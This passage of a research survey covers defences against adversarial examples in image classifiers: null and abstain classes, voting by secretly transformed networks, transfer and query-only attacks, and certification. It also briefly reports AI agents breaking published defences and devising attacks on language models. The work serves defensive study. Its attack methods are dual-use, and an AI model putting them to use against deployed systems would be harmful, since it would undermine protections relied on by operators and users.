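| Outside images and blends | 4.8% | 15.0% | 25.4% | 16.9% | 21.5% |

The second row supports the case against relying on adversarial examples. A null class trained on many-step FGSM examples stopped FGSM completely but did little against the other two attacks on photographs. It also rejected only 0.82% of the CIFAR-100 photographs, so almost all of them received a CIFAR-10 label. On digits it generalised better, rejecting about 81% of printed letters.

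The Carlini–Wagner columns use 200 examples each, built from 100 images, so a rate of 21.5% could easily be off by five points. The attack was reasonably strong, with κ set to 20 for digits and 10 for photographs. With κ = 0, even the undefended digit network gave the true label for 97% of the examples. The dustbin class did fairly well against the high-confidence examples on digits, but less well on photographs.

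### Choosing the outside images

The protection depends heavily on which outside images the defender picks. Abbasi and colleagues suggest running the candidate images through an ordinary classifier and counting how many get each label. A good set spreads evenly over the labels. SVHN, a collection of house-number images, is a poor null set for CIFAR-10 because the classifier puts most SVHN images under just five of the ten labels.

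They trained a null class on each set, without blends, to test the idea:

| Rejected by the CIFAR-10 classifier | Trained on SVHN | Trained on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 99.94% | 93.44% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 3.82% | 95.30% |
| FGSM examples | 0% | 36.81% |
| DeepFool examples | 0.05% | 33.20% |
| Clean CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.07% | 5.69% |

The classifier trained on house numbers had learned to recognise house numbers and very little else. An outside dataset can therefore have its own distinctive features, just as an attack does. CIFAR-100 photographs look much more like CIFAR-10 ones, so the classifier trained on them had to learn finer differences, and it rejected house numbers without having seen any. It also rejected far more clean photographs, much as the outlier class trained on JSMA examples rejected more clean digits.

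With both outside images and blends, the classifier's results on clean inputs were as follows.

| Task | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, with dustbin | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.50% | 99.48% | 0.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.53% | 86.65% | 8.74% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.52% | 73.37% | 5.02% |

On CIFAR-10, the network would probably have mislabelled many of the clean photographs it rejected. Wrong labels on clean photographs fell from 9.47% to 4.61%, while correct labels fell by 3.88 points. A defender might well accept losing those correct labels to avoid the wrong ones. But if one photograph in a thousand is adversarial, the classifier rejects about 87 clean photographs for each adversarial one it could catch.

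A null class trained on well-chosen outside images still fails to reject some kinds of images. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, Abbasi and colleagues took outside images from TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. The null class rejected about 98% of new images from the same collection and nearly all the images from LSUN, which was not used in training. But it rejected only 16.25% of house numbers, and the classifier gave 67.75% of them a label with more than 50% confidence. OpenMax, an older method that rejects inputs using a confidence threshold, rejected 62.4% of the house numbers.

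### Blended digits and shuffled tiles

Training the null class on blends alone worked much better on digits than on photographs. Against DeepFool, it cut the error rate from 98.1% to 12.1% on digits, but only from 43.2% to 40.4% on photographs.

Since random noise cannot cover the space of digit images, Roos added two kinds of null sample that lie closer to real digits. One is the average of two different digits, much like the blends of Abbasi and colleagues. The other is a single digit cut into square tiles, ranging from single pixels to quarters of the image, and shuffled. Large tiles preserve strokes and curves, so the network has to learn how the parts of a digit fit together rather than just detect familiar strokes.

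Roos trained 30 classifiers of each type, using every combination of noise, blends and shuffled tiles as null samples. Null samples made up half of the training data. Clean accuracy was about 99%, slightly below the 99.23% of classifiers trained without null samples. Under FGSM attacks with ε from 0 to 1, classifiers trained on blends made few errors up to an ε of about 0.6, and those trained on shuffled tiles made few from about 0.5 upwards. Classifiers trained on both made almost no errors over the whole range.

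Roos attributes the effect of the blends to MNIST's pixel values. Nearly every pixel is either black or white, so the images lie close to the corners of a 784-dimensional cube. FGSM moves an image away from its corner. At ε = 0.2, black becomes 0.2 and white becomes 0.8. Blends also lie away from the corners, because a pixel that is black in one digit and white in the other becomes mid-grey. After training on blends, the network assigns digit labels near the corners and the null label in between.

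The grey haze may explain this too. A network could reject both blends and FGSM examples by checking for too many grey pixels. The check would not work on ordinary photographs, which are full of intermediate shades. This fits the weak results for blends on CIFAR-10. Roos did not try an L0 attack that turns a few pixels completely black or white, which would leave no haze even on digits. The shuffled tiles might help against such an attack, because they also consist mostly of black and white pixels.

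The best of these classifiers rejected nearly every digit altered with an ε above 0.1. Roos acknowledges that many of those digits are still easy to read, and the classifier would score poorly under the penalty that Chen and colleagues propose for early rejections. Roos suggests also training on digits with random noise, labelled with their true classes, so that the classifier would accept altered digits that are still readable, but did not test this.

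### Attackers who know about the null class

Roos generated every adversarial example on classifiers trained without null samples and never attacked the null-trained classifiers directly. The baseline classifiers had an eleventh output but were never trained to use it, so FGSM did not steer the examples away from the null class. Roos also leaves testing with PGD to future work. The near-zero error rates therefore apply only to an attacker who is unaware of the defence and uses a single gradient step. The outlier class also did well on digits, but only against attackers who did not know about it.

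The transfer tests on the dustbin class have the same limit. Abbasi and colleagues assume that the attacker has clean samples but no null samples and doesn't know which defence the target uses. In the longer paper, they did look at the defended network's own gradients. They moved clean images in the directions given by several attacks and recorded which labels the network gave along the way. The images entered the dustbin region more often than they entered the region of a wrong label. When they moved an image towards another image of the same class, it mostly kept its true label.

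Abbasi and colleagues conclude that direct attacks become harder, because the attacker has to skip over the rejected regions and may need more steps or larger changes. That is plausible, but they did not measure how many attacks succeed when the attacker tries to avoid the dustbin. The Carlini and Wagner attack can guide an image through a null region and out the other side, so such regions are not much of an obstacle to it.

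In *Background Class Defense Against Adversarial Examples*, McCoyd and Wagner (2018) tested a closely related idea by filling the extra class with one large, varied set of background images. On handwritten characters, this helped detect simple attacks but not advanced ones.

MagNet, a different defence that also needs no adversarial examples in training, did face an attacker who knew how it worked. It rejects inputs that lie far from the normal data and repairs those that lie close before classifying them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, trained their own copy of the whole defence and used adversarial examples built on it to defeat the original. The changes to the images were no easier to see than those that fool an undefended network. An attacker could attack a dustbin class the same way, since printed letters and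 CIFAR-100 photographs are freely available and blends need only the training data.

Extended distillation was the only one of the three null-class designs tested against a direct attack designed to avoid the null class, and the evasion window remained. The results for the dustbin class and for Roos's null images don't show how much an informed attacker would have to change an input. Blends at least put null samples between the classes, where such an attacker has to pass, but each blend is the midpoint of a straight line between two images, and the attacker can take any route.

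Later work in this line has returned to using adversarial examples. Armon Barton's PadNet has a "none of the above" class made by linear interpolation between images. Kallis (2023), in *Detecting and Defending Against Different Families of Adversarial Example Attacks*, tried to widen that class by mixing versions of the same image altered by different attacks. On average, ten attacks succeeded 12% of the time against the best model of this kind, compared with 77% against the best model trained with Mixup, a standard blending technique.

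## Rejection when several secretly transformed models disagree

Every null class described so far learned what to reject from examples, and most let through attacks that left different traces. Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *Buffer Zone based Defense against Adversarial Examples in Image Classification*, rejected images without training a null class. Several networks classify the same image, each after its own fixed secret transformation, and the system returns null unless they all give the same label. The researchers called the regions where the networks disagree buffer zones, and later barrier zones.

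### How disagreement creates a rejected band

Suppose an attacker gradually alters a photograph of a cat. One network starts to label it "dog" at an L2 distance of 1.0, and another at 1.5. Between those distances the networks disagree, so the system returns null. The attacker must therefore reach 1.5, and the attack succeeds there only because both networks assign the same wrong label. Adding a third network either widens this range or leaves it unchanged.

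The band is only as wide as the gap between the networks' boundaries, which Tramèr and colleagues found to be small for ordinary networks. Such networks also tend to choose the same wrong label. Using different designs doesn't change this enough to stop attacks. When Mahmood and colleagues paired a ResNet56 with a VGG16, two standard image networks, their strongest attack got past the pair 37% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 72% for a single undefended network.

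Each network has its own transformation c(x) = Ax + b, followed by a change of image size, which makes the networks differ more. The matrix A mixes the pixels, and b adds a fixed offset to them. Each network trains on clean images transformed this way. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 grey-scale images of clothing in ten classes, A and b are both random. On CIFAR-10, a random A reduced accuracy too much, so A leaves the image unchanged and b adds random offsets to about 35% of the pixels. The largest version has eight networks, which receive images between 32 and 104 pixels across.

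The attacker can add only one change η to the image, and the transformations are meant to turn it into a different change for each network:

A(x + η) + b = (Ax + b) + Aη

The offset b does not appear in the last term, so on CIFAR-10, where A does nothing, all the networks receive the same η, enlarged to different sizes. Mahmood and colleagues treat the whole transformation as linear, so they count the offset as part of the change each network receives. The offsets may still lead the networks to learn different features, but on photographs they don't scramble the attack.

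### An attacker with all the training data

The attacker in the 2019 tests is much stronger than the one Hosseini and colleagues considered, who had 150 images of digits. The 2019 attacker has the full training set of 50,000 photographs or 60,000 clothing images and can query the target without limit, though the target returns only labels. The attack follows the steps of Papernot and colleagues for four rounds, but starts from the whole training set.

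The extra data makes the attack much more successful. In *Besting the Black-Box*, the published version of the work, Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 network with FGSM. The success rate rose from 24.7% when the attacker started with 0.3% of the training data to 66.6% with all of it.

The researchers then ran six attacks on the finished surrogate. The strongest was usually the momentum iterative method (MIM), which takes ten small FGSM-like steps, each partly continuing in the direction of the previous ones. On CIFAR-10, the attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.05 on a scale of length 1. The attack success rate is the defence's error rate on adversarial versions of images that it labelled correctly before the attack.

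### Weighing the cost against the protection

Because of that last condition, attack success alone makes a defence look better than it is. A system could reject every difficult image and then be tested only on easy ones. Mahmood and colleagues therefore combine attack success with the loss of clean accuracy:

δ = γ + (p − γ) · α

Here p is the clean accuracy of the undefended network, γ is the drop in accuracy that the defence causes, and α is the attack success rate. The defence labels a share p − γ of clean images correctly, and the attack misleads a fraction α of those. The rest, a share (p − γ)(1 − α), get either the true label or null under attack, and δ is p minus this share. A smaller δ is better, and a system that always answers null gets the worst possible value, δ = p.

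Suppose an undefended network labels 90 of 100 images correctly, and an attack misleads it on 20% of those. The loss δ is 18 images, which leaves 72 correct. A defence cuts the attack's success rate to 8% but lowers clean accuracy to 75%. Now δ = 15 + 75 × 0.08 = 21, which leaves 69 correct. The defence stops more than half of the successful attacks, but the drop in clean accuracy loses more images than this saves. If a stronger attack misled the undefended network on 60% of the images it labels correctly, δ without the defence would be 54, and the same defence would be well worth having. The defended and undefended networks break even when the attack on the undefended network succeeds about 23% of the time.

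### What unanimity stops

The table gives the success rate of the best untargeted attack in the 2019 tests. The confidence threshold is a simpler defence that Mahmood and colleagues tried for comparison, in which one ordinary network returns null unless it gives some label a probability of at least 99%.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | δ in points, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | Attack success, Fashion-MNIST |
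|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 93% | 72% | 66 | 94% | 90% |
| One ordinary network, 99% threshold | 79% | 11% | 22 | 85% | 50% |
| One transformed network | 90% | 56% | 53 | – | – |
| Two designs, no transformations | 85% | 37% | 39 | – | – |
| Two transformed networks | 85% | 32% | 36 | 85% | 33% |
| Four transformed networks | 81% | 14% | 23 | 83% | 20% |
| Eight transformed networks | 76% | 7% | 22 | 77% | 11% |

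The paper's summary reports attack success below 11% for a drop of 11 to 18 points in clean accuracy, but the smallest drops come with higher attack success. With four networks, clean accuracy falls by 11 or 12 points, and 14% of the attacks on photographs and 20% of those on clothing succeed. With eight networks, it falls by 17 points on both datasets.

Much of the protection seems to come from requiring the networks to agree. Two transformed networks did only five points better than two untransformed networks with different designs, at the same clean accuracy. Mahmood and colleagues did not test four or eight untransformed networks, so it is unclear how much the transformations add in the larger versions. The transformed networks also do not fail independently. One alone let 56% of attacks through, so eight independent ones would have let through at most 0.56⁸, or about 1%, but the actual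 eight let through 7%.

On photographs, the single network with a threshold did as well by the δ measure as all eight transformed networks, and it needed no retraining. On images of clothing, this network failed half the time. Mahmood and colleagues also note that an attacker could defeat a threshold by building examples that make the surrogate very confident, but their tests largely omit this kind of attack. Their version of the Carlini and Wagner attack misled even the undefended CIFAR-10 network only 2% of the time, which suggests that they ran it without the large confidence margin κ that helps its examples transfer.

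A real experiment on CIFAR-10 gave a result similar to the invented example above. When the attacker had to produce one particular wrong label, the best attack succeeded 19% of the time against the undefended network and 3% against the eight transformed ones. The values of δ were 18 and 19 points, so the harm from the defence slightly outweighed the 16-point drop in attack success.

The measure also assumes that an attacker alters every image. If attacks are rarer, clean accuracy matters more. With the untargeted figures for CIFAR-10, eight networks do better than one undefended network only if at least 28% of all images are adversarial. This comparison counts a rejected clean image as no better than a wrong label, which is too harsh if a person can easily check the image. But that person would have many images to check. The eight networks fail to label 24% of clean images correctly, and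 most of these failures are probably rejections, because the networks rarely agree on the same wrong label.

Requiring unanimity also makes it easier to force a rejection, since an attacker only has to change the answer of one of the eight networks. The 2021 version mentions an attacker who floods the system with images that it will reject, but leaves the problem to future work.

### The retest with more and less data

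In *Beware the Black-Box*, three of the designers and a new colleague retested the defence along with eight others. They gave the attacker between 1% and 100% of the training data. The table shows how often MIM succeeded. The attacker could query the target in every row except the last.

| Training data held | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, two networks | CIFAR-10, eight networks | Fashion-MNIST, undefended | Fashion-MNIST, two networks | Fashion-MNIST, eight networks |
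|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.7% | 10.4% | 0.7% | 52.5% | 8.9% | 1.0% |
| 25% | 40.3% | 17.2% | 2.9% | 86.5% | 29.3% | 5.7% |
| 50% | 57.4% | 25.8% | 5.3% | 89.3% | 28.2% | 7.0% |
| 75% | 60.8% | 26.4% | 5.8% | 88.6% | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| 100% | 74.1% | 24.8% | 7.4% | 88.9% | 26.9% | 8.0% |
| 100%, no queries | 61.6% | 30.1% | 10.8% | 64.9% | 20.2% | 9.7% |

Eight networks held up well at every level. Against an attacker with the full data and queries, they reduced MIM's success by 66.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 80.9 on Fashion-MNIST, while seven of the nine defences on each dataset gained less than 25 points against any attack. The eight networks lost 17.13 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 15.77 on Fashion-MNIST.

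Whether the defence is worth losing 17 points of clean accuracy depends on the attacker. Against an attacker using MIM with all the data, the eight networks assign the true label or null to about 70% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 24% for the undefended network. If the attacker has only 1% of the data, the shares are 75% and 74%, so the defence adds almost no protection.

Surprisingly, in the last row of the table, the attacker who sent no queries did better against eight networks than the one with unlimited queries. On Fashion-MNIST the difference is small enough to be due to chance, but the first paper's results for CIFAR-10 show the same pattern, with MIM succeeding 10% of the time without queries and 7% with them. The text of that paper nevertheless states that the attack without queries is never the stronger one. In the 2021 version, the two attacks succeed about equally often.

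The published text of *Beware the Black-Box* gives the loss of training data as one reason why defences that reject do well. The attack discards every image that the target labels null, and eight networks return null often, so the surrogate has less to learn from. An attacker can easily avoid this loss by keeping the true labels of those images, which they already know. They could also add a null output to the surrogate, which had worked slightly better for Hosseini and colleagues. The query-based figures for eight networks therefore probably understate what an attacker with the same access could do.

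### Attacks that need no surrogate

The 2019 paper left out boundary attacks on the grounds that they need too many queries. These attacks query the target directly, without a surrogate. They send it many versions of one image, find the boundary between two labels by binary search, and use the target's outputs to estimate which way to move along it. Mahmood and colleagues ran two of them for the 2021 version and found them "much stronger" than the surrogate attacks. Several defences, including the single network with a confidence threshold, failed every time.

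A fixed set of eight networks gives the same answer whenever a query is repeated, which helps the attacker locate its decision boundaries. The system therefore draws a few of the eight at random for each query and requires only those to agree. Answers near a boundary then vary, which makes the attacker's estimates less accurate. With six networks drawn from eight, boundary attacks succeeded 13% of the time on CIFAR-10. With two drawn from eight, they succeeded 8% of the time on Fashion-MNIST, where adversarial training did better, at 4%.

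Surrogate attacks on the eight fixed networks succeeded 7.4% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 10.1% on Fashion-MNIST, much as before. Drawing two networks at random may weaken the defence against these attacks, because there are only 28 possible pairs and an attacker who resubmits the same image needs just one pair to agree on a wrong label.

### What rests on secrecy

Mahmood and colleagues compare their defence to a cipher with a public method and a secret key. The attacker may know what kinds of transformation the networks use and how the defender draws them at random, but not which ones the defender drew. Attack success varied by about one point across five runs with freshly drawn transformations, so the results aren't explained by a lucky draw.

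But the attacker in the tests did not use this public knowledge. Their surrogate was one small network with no transformation and no vote. An attacker could instead draw eight transformations of their own, train eight networks on the same data, and search for one change that misleads all of them. This would take roughly as much work as building the defence. Mahmood and colleagues argue that copying the defence is infeasible because there are exponentially many possible transformations, but this attack does not require finding the defender's own. An existing technique, expectation over transformation, searches for changes that work on average across random transformations. The 2019 supplement describes it and proposes testing a surrogate built from a small representative set of transformations, but leaves that test to future work. Without such a defended surrogate, the tests provide little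 evidence about an attacker who has read the paper.

The supplement also claims that the protection does not depend on keeping the transformations private, because a wide buffer zone is hard to cross even for someone who knows where it is. No experiment supports this. The evidence for wide zones is a map of the labels around a single CIFAR-10 photograph, which shows a null region between the true label and the wrong ones. The map covers only two directions, the average of the networks' gradients and random noise, whereas an attacker would look for the narrowest crossing in any direction.

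If the transformations leaked, an attacker could train networks with the same ones. If the parameters leaked too, the attacker could attack the eight networks directly by adding up their losses, because the transformations are simple enough for gradients to pass through. Carlini and Wagner had defeated Feinman and colleagues' detector with such a sum. After such a leak, the only protection would be the extra distance an image must move before all eight networks give it the same wrong label. Mahmood and colleagues did not measure that distance.

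## Transfer attacks from surrogates that copy the defence

The attacker who faced the secretly transformed networks built every adversarial example on one undefended network, and most published tests of transfer attacks do the same. An attacker who expects a defence can start from a defended model instead. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* measured how much this helps, using nine attacks and 181 image classifiers, none of which had a null class. It also treated the choice of surrogate as a game between attacker and defender.

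### The game and its payoffs

The defender deploys either a defended or an undefended classifier. The attacker builds adversarial examples on either a defended or an undefended surrogate, and neither sees the other's choice. The attacker's payoff is the share of images that the target mislabels, and the defender's is the share it labels correctly, so one side's gain is the other's loss.

The defended classifiers came from RobustBench, a public collection of models trained to resist attack. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table gives the attacker's average payoff with VNI-FGSM, a multi-step version of FGSM designed to transfer well.

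| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, undefended target | CIFAR-10, defended target | ImageNet, undefended target | ImageNet, defended target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.98% | 12.28% | 24.22% | 28.34% |
| Undefended | 85.55% | 15.68% | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 29.82% | 29.47% | 34.84% | 36.41% |

On CIFAR-10, the defender has a lower error rate with a defended classifier whichever surrogate the attacker picks, though only by 0.35 percentage points if the surrogate is defended too. The attacker can work this out and will choose a defended surrogate, which raises the error rate from 15.68% to 29.47%. Neither side can then gain by changing only its own choice, so this pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium.

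On ImageNet, no pair of fixed choices is stable in this way. Against a defended surrogate, the undefended classifier makes fewer errors than the defended one. But if the defender switches to it, the attacker can switch to an undefended surrogate and raise the error rate to 58.16%. The defender's best strategy is to choose at random, deploying the undefended classifier with a probability u that makes both surrogates equally good for the attacker:

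58.16u + 30.01(1 − u) = 34.84u + 36.41(1 − u)

This gives u = 0.215 and an error rate of 36.07%. By the same reasoning, the attacker should use an undefended surrogate only 5.3% of the time.

The first row of the table shows why a defender might sometimes leave out the defence. The attack from a defended surrogate adds 10.62 points to the error rate of undefended classifiers and 8.07 points to that of defended ones. The defence therefore prevents 2.55 points of added error, but it lowers accuracy on clean photographs by 4.12 points. A null class that rejects many clean inputs could do more harm than good for the same reason.

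### What secrecy is worth

The researchers also considered the case where the defender announces the choice before the attacker responds. The defender can no longer keep the attacker uncertain, so the best option on ImageNet is to deploy the defended classifier and accept an error rate of 36.41%, which is 0.34 points higher than without the announcement.

When the defender announced its choice, it lost between 0.02 and 1.04 points in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, and nothing in the other seven. If the attacker can also pick the best attack, the loss is zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet. These figures support the researchers' warning about revealing a defence, but the effect is tiny because an attacker who has analysed the game will nearly always use a defended surrogate. Secrecy helps much more against an attacker who guesses wrongly.

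### How much undefended surrogates understate the threat

Earlier benchmarks of transfer attacks used only undefended surrogates. To estimate how much this distorted their results, the researchers compared an attacker who could use either defended or undefended surrogates with one limited to undefended surrogates. Both could choose among all nine attacks.

On CIFAR-10, the restricted attacker's best attack against defended targets was OPS, with an error rate of 16.89%. OPS was also the strongest attack in the comparison by Wang and colleagues. The unrestricted attacker used VNI-FGSM on a defended surrogate and reached 29.47%, which is 12.58 points higher. On ImageNet the difference was 4.22 points.

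These error rates include the mistakes that the targets make without any attack. After subtracting those, the error added by the attack rises from 4.61 to 17.19 points on CIFAR-10 (a factor of 3.73) and from 3.67 to 7.89 points on ImageNet (a factor of 2.15). The defended classifiers still labelled about 70% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, but the standard test had missed most of the added error.

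The attacker doesn't need an especially robust surrogate. The researchers ranked the defended CIFAR-10 models by their resistance to direct attack and took one surrogate at random from each tenth of the ranking. A surrogate's resistance did not reliably predict how well its examples transferred to other defended models. Not every attack benefited from a defended surrogate. On ImageNet, BIA and SSAH, two of the weakest attacks, did slightly better against defended targets when the examples were made on an undefended surrogate than on the median defended one.

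### Adversarially trained models as surrogates

A month later, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) reported a larger effect in *Defense That Attacks*. They collected 36 network designs, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. For the main transfer test, they used four small designs as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, again in both versions.

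They attacked 2,000 ImageNet photographs with MIG, a multi-step attack that averages gradients over copies of the image at different brightness levels. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 16/255. The table gives the targets' average accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Surrogate | Ordinary target | Adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
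| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

The adversarially trained convolutional networks in the collection label 57% to 69% of clean photographs correctly. Very roughly, then, attacks from ordinary surrogates lower the accuracy of adversarially trained targets by 15 points, and attacks from adversarially trained surrogates lower it by 50. Adversarially trained surrogates also had the advantage when the surrogate was a convolutional network and the target was a vision transformer, and vice versa.

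To look for a cause, Awad and colleagues mapped which pixels most influenced a network's answer. On a photograph of an ostrich, an adversarially trained network relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied more on feather texture and patches of background. The researchers argue that different adversarially trained models learn the same object-level features, so a change that disrupts those features in one model will also disrupt them in the others. This is plausible, but the maps cover only a few examples and do not test the explanation directly.

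The two studies disagree about undefended targets. Against these targets, defended surrogates did much worse than undefended ones in the transparency study, but Awad and colleagues found that they did better. The size of the changes may explain the disagreement. Awad and colleagues used a limit of 16/255, which is four times the limit that the transparency study used on ImageNet. It is also eight times the 2/255 limit that they used in adversarial training, so the 13.16% doesn't show how well adversarial training works against small changes. Both studies still found that a defended surrogate is usually the better choice against a defended target.

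### Copying a null class

Neither study used a null class, so applying their results to one is an inference. Hosseini and colleagues and *Beware the Black-Box* both suggested that null answers leave the attacker's surrogate with little to learn from. But the attacker in the transparency study sent no queries while preparing an attack, and did much more damage by starting from a model that someone else had defended.

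An attacker could use a published method and public data to train a surrogate with a null class, and would then rely much less on the target's answers. A null class is also harder to hide than adversarial training, which leaves the list of outputs unchanged. Unless the system disguises its rejections, a single null output reveals that the class exists. The attacker may learn little about the target's boundaries from that output, but does learn which kind of surrogate to train.

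Tests with real null classes give mixed results on how much copying the defence would help an attacker. The best attacks from a defended surrogate often got past the outlier class on malware and digits, but rarely got past Hosseini's 2019 redesign.

The new results might not carry over fully to null-class labelling. Adversarially trained models may share weak points because they learn the same features of the object. A null class trained on adversarial examples can instead learn the traces of a particular attack, and two null classes share those traces only if they were trained similarly. Both studies also used untargeted attacks, which could push examples into the null class, so the attacker would have to aim for an ordinary label.

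### Attacks that only query the target

Query-only attacks, such as the boundary attacks on the transformed networks, use no surrogate, so they don't depend on examples transferring. If the target returns probabilities, the attacker can make small changes to an image and keep those that lower the probability of the true label.

If the target returns only labels, the attacker can disguise a photograph of a cat by starting with one that the target already labels "dog" and moving it as far towards the cat as the label allows. By halving the remaining interval with each query, they can find the edge of the "dog" region in ten queries, to within a thousandth of the distance between the two photographs. They then look for directions in which the region extends closer to the cat, and repeat the search from there.

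Null answers do little to hinder this attack, because at each step the attacker only needs to know whether the label is still "dog". Both "null" and "cat" mean that the image has moved too far. A null answer is therefore as useful here as any other failed attempt, although it is reasonable to assume that attackers learn little from null answers when they use them as labels to train a surrogate. A null class can still help if it forces the attacker to stop further from the cat image, where the change is easier to see.

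Failed attempts can also help to train a surrogate. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, combine queries with transfer in an attack on one image at a time:

1. Label a few hundred ordinary images similar to the chosen one by querying the target.
2. Train a small surrogate on those answers.
3. Build an adversarial example on the surrogate and send it to the target.
4. If it fails, add it to the training set with the target's answer, shrink the region to search, and go back to step 2.

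With about 490 queries per image, the method changed the label of all 100 ImageNet photographs tested. The largest change to any pixel averaged 0.153 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.180 for the best query-only attack in the comparison. On CIFAR-10, with about 290 queries, the figures were 0.061 and 0.071.

Chistyakova and Pautov also prove that the attack succeeds within a fixed number of rounds. The proof assumes that the attacker can always find an adversarial example for the surrogate, even as the search region shrinks, and it counts any change of label as a success. Against a classifier with a null class, the attack as written could stop the first time the classifier answers null, so the proof does not guarantee a wrong ordinary label. An attacker could change the stopping rule and use the null answers to train the surrogate to predict what the target rejects. Nobody appears to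 have tested that version against a null class.

### Limiting and logging queries

The transparency study treats query limits as the main remedy for these attacks. In *Contract And Conquer*, the average change was 0.153 on ImageNet, nearly ten times the 4/255 bound common in robustness tests, and 0.061 on CIFAR-10, about twice the usual 8/255. These results suggest that a limit of a few hundred queries does not stop the attacks, but leaves the attacker with larger changes that people and detectors may notice more easily.

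Logging queries could also help, because a search along a boundary sends the target many near-copies of one image, which ordinary users rarely do. A null class adds another signal, since someone exploring the edge of a rejected region might get a null for half of their queries.

How clearly this stands out depends on the false rejection rate. An ordinary user who sends 400 images gets about two nulls at a rate of 0.5%, as with Grosse and colleagues' digit classifier, and about 35 at 8.74%, as with the dustbin class on CIFAR-10. An attacker with 200 nulls would be conspicuous in either case, but could spread the queries over many accounts or mix them with clean images. A null class that rejects fewer clean inputs makes both tactics harder, because fewer nulls are then enough to raise suspicion.

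Query limits and logs do little against a finished transfer attack, which may need to send the target only one image. Strict limits would hinder attacks that rely on many queries, but they could push attackers towards defended surrogates, a route the limits don't make any harder.

### AI agents that write the attacks

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can design an attack for a particular defence, which used to require an expert. The benchmark gives an agent the code of a published defence and 1,000 images to alter within a set limit. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy under attack falls below half its accuracy on clean images.

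For the first version of the benchmark, in March 2025, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected 51 defence implementations from researchers' own code and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. By July, the best combination of agents could break 87% of the simplified defences but only 37% of the real ones. The gap between models was also much wider on the real defences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newer Claude Opus 4 broke 75% and 79% of the simplified defences, but 13% and 30% of the real ones.

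In the March version, the best agent on real code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 defences to run in a usable form and obtained gradients from 22. It carried out a successful FGSM step on 13 and a many-step attack on 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library. Most failures therefore came before the attack itself, in running unfamiliar code and getting gradients through components that block them.

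A null class would probably be easier for an agent to attack than many of these defences, because it does not block gradients. The agent would still have to get the code running and steer the attack away from the null class. The benchmark gives agents the defence itself, so its scores do not measure how well they would attack a hidden target through a surrogate.

The July 2025 figures are a poor guide to what agents can do now. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) gave agents a written description of several security tests for small medical prediction models, but no working code. The tests included an FGSM attack through a surrogate and a simple query-only boundary attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed all 18 runs correctly, for about $12 in total. The task was easier than breaking a published defence because the agent had step-by-step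 instructions.

Agents can also devise new attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), agents developed language-model attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods and also worked on other models and tasks. Image classifiers are a different kind of target, but the work is similar because the agent can measure each attempt and improve on it. Defenders can no longer assume that an adaptive attack is too much work for most attackers.

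## Abstain classes with guarantees against every small perturbation

The evidence for the null classes described so far comes from attacks that failed, and a stronger attack could still succeed. A certificate is a proof that no change to an input within a given limit can make the classifier mislabel it. It covers every attack within that limit, whichever surrogate the attacker used and whether or not they have the target's parameters. In *Provably robust classification of adversarial examples with detection*, Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021) trained a classifier with a null class, which they called the abstain class, so that they could certify its behaviour. They argued that detectors need proofs because adaptive attacks had broken most earlier detectors.

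*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks designed for certification, points out that a network can be hard to mislead even when nobody can prove it. Exact proofs are NP-hard for networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, so computing them can take far too long for large networks. Practical methods are conservative. They may fail to certify a safe input, but if they work as intended, they never certify an unsafe one.

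A certificate also provides no guarantee for changes outside its limit. For example, one that covers L-infinity changes of up to 0.3 doesn't cover an attack that turns a few black pixels white, since each of those pixels changes by 1.

### Bounding the outputs over a whole region

The usual low-compute method is interval bound propagation (IBP). It starts with the range of values each pixel can take and computes the range each neuron can take, layer by layer.

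Suppose a neuron has two inputs, 0.5 and 0.3, with weights 2 and −3 and a bias of 0.5. Its output is 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.6. An attacker can shift each input by up to 0.1. The output is highest when the first input rises to 0.6 and the second falls to 0.2, which gives 1.1. It is lowest when both inputs are 0.4, which gives 0.1. Every allowed shift therefore keeps the output between 0.1 and 1.1. With shifts of up to 0.2, the range would be −0.4 to 1.6, and a ReLU would raise the lower end to 0.

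For a whole layer with weights W and bias b, let m be the midpoints of the incoming ranges and r half their widths. Then

- upper bounds = ReLU(W·m + |W|·r + b)
- lower bounds = ReLU(W·m − |W|·r + b)

The last layer has no ReLU. The calculation takes about as long as running the network twice.

The ranges are often wider than they need to be, because IBP ignores how neurons' values depend on each other. If two neurons copy the same pixel, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and a later neuron subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but IBP gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. These errors build up with every layer.

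Without an abstain class, the proof has to show that the true label outscores every wrong label throughout the region. With one, it's enough that at each point either the true label or the abstain class does. For a true label y, abstain class a and wrong label k, the condition is

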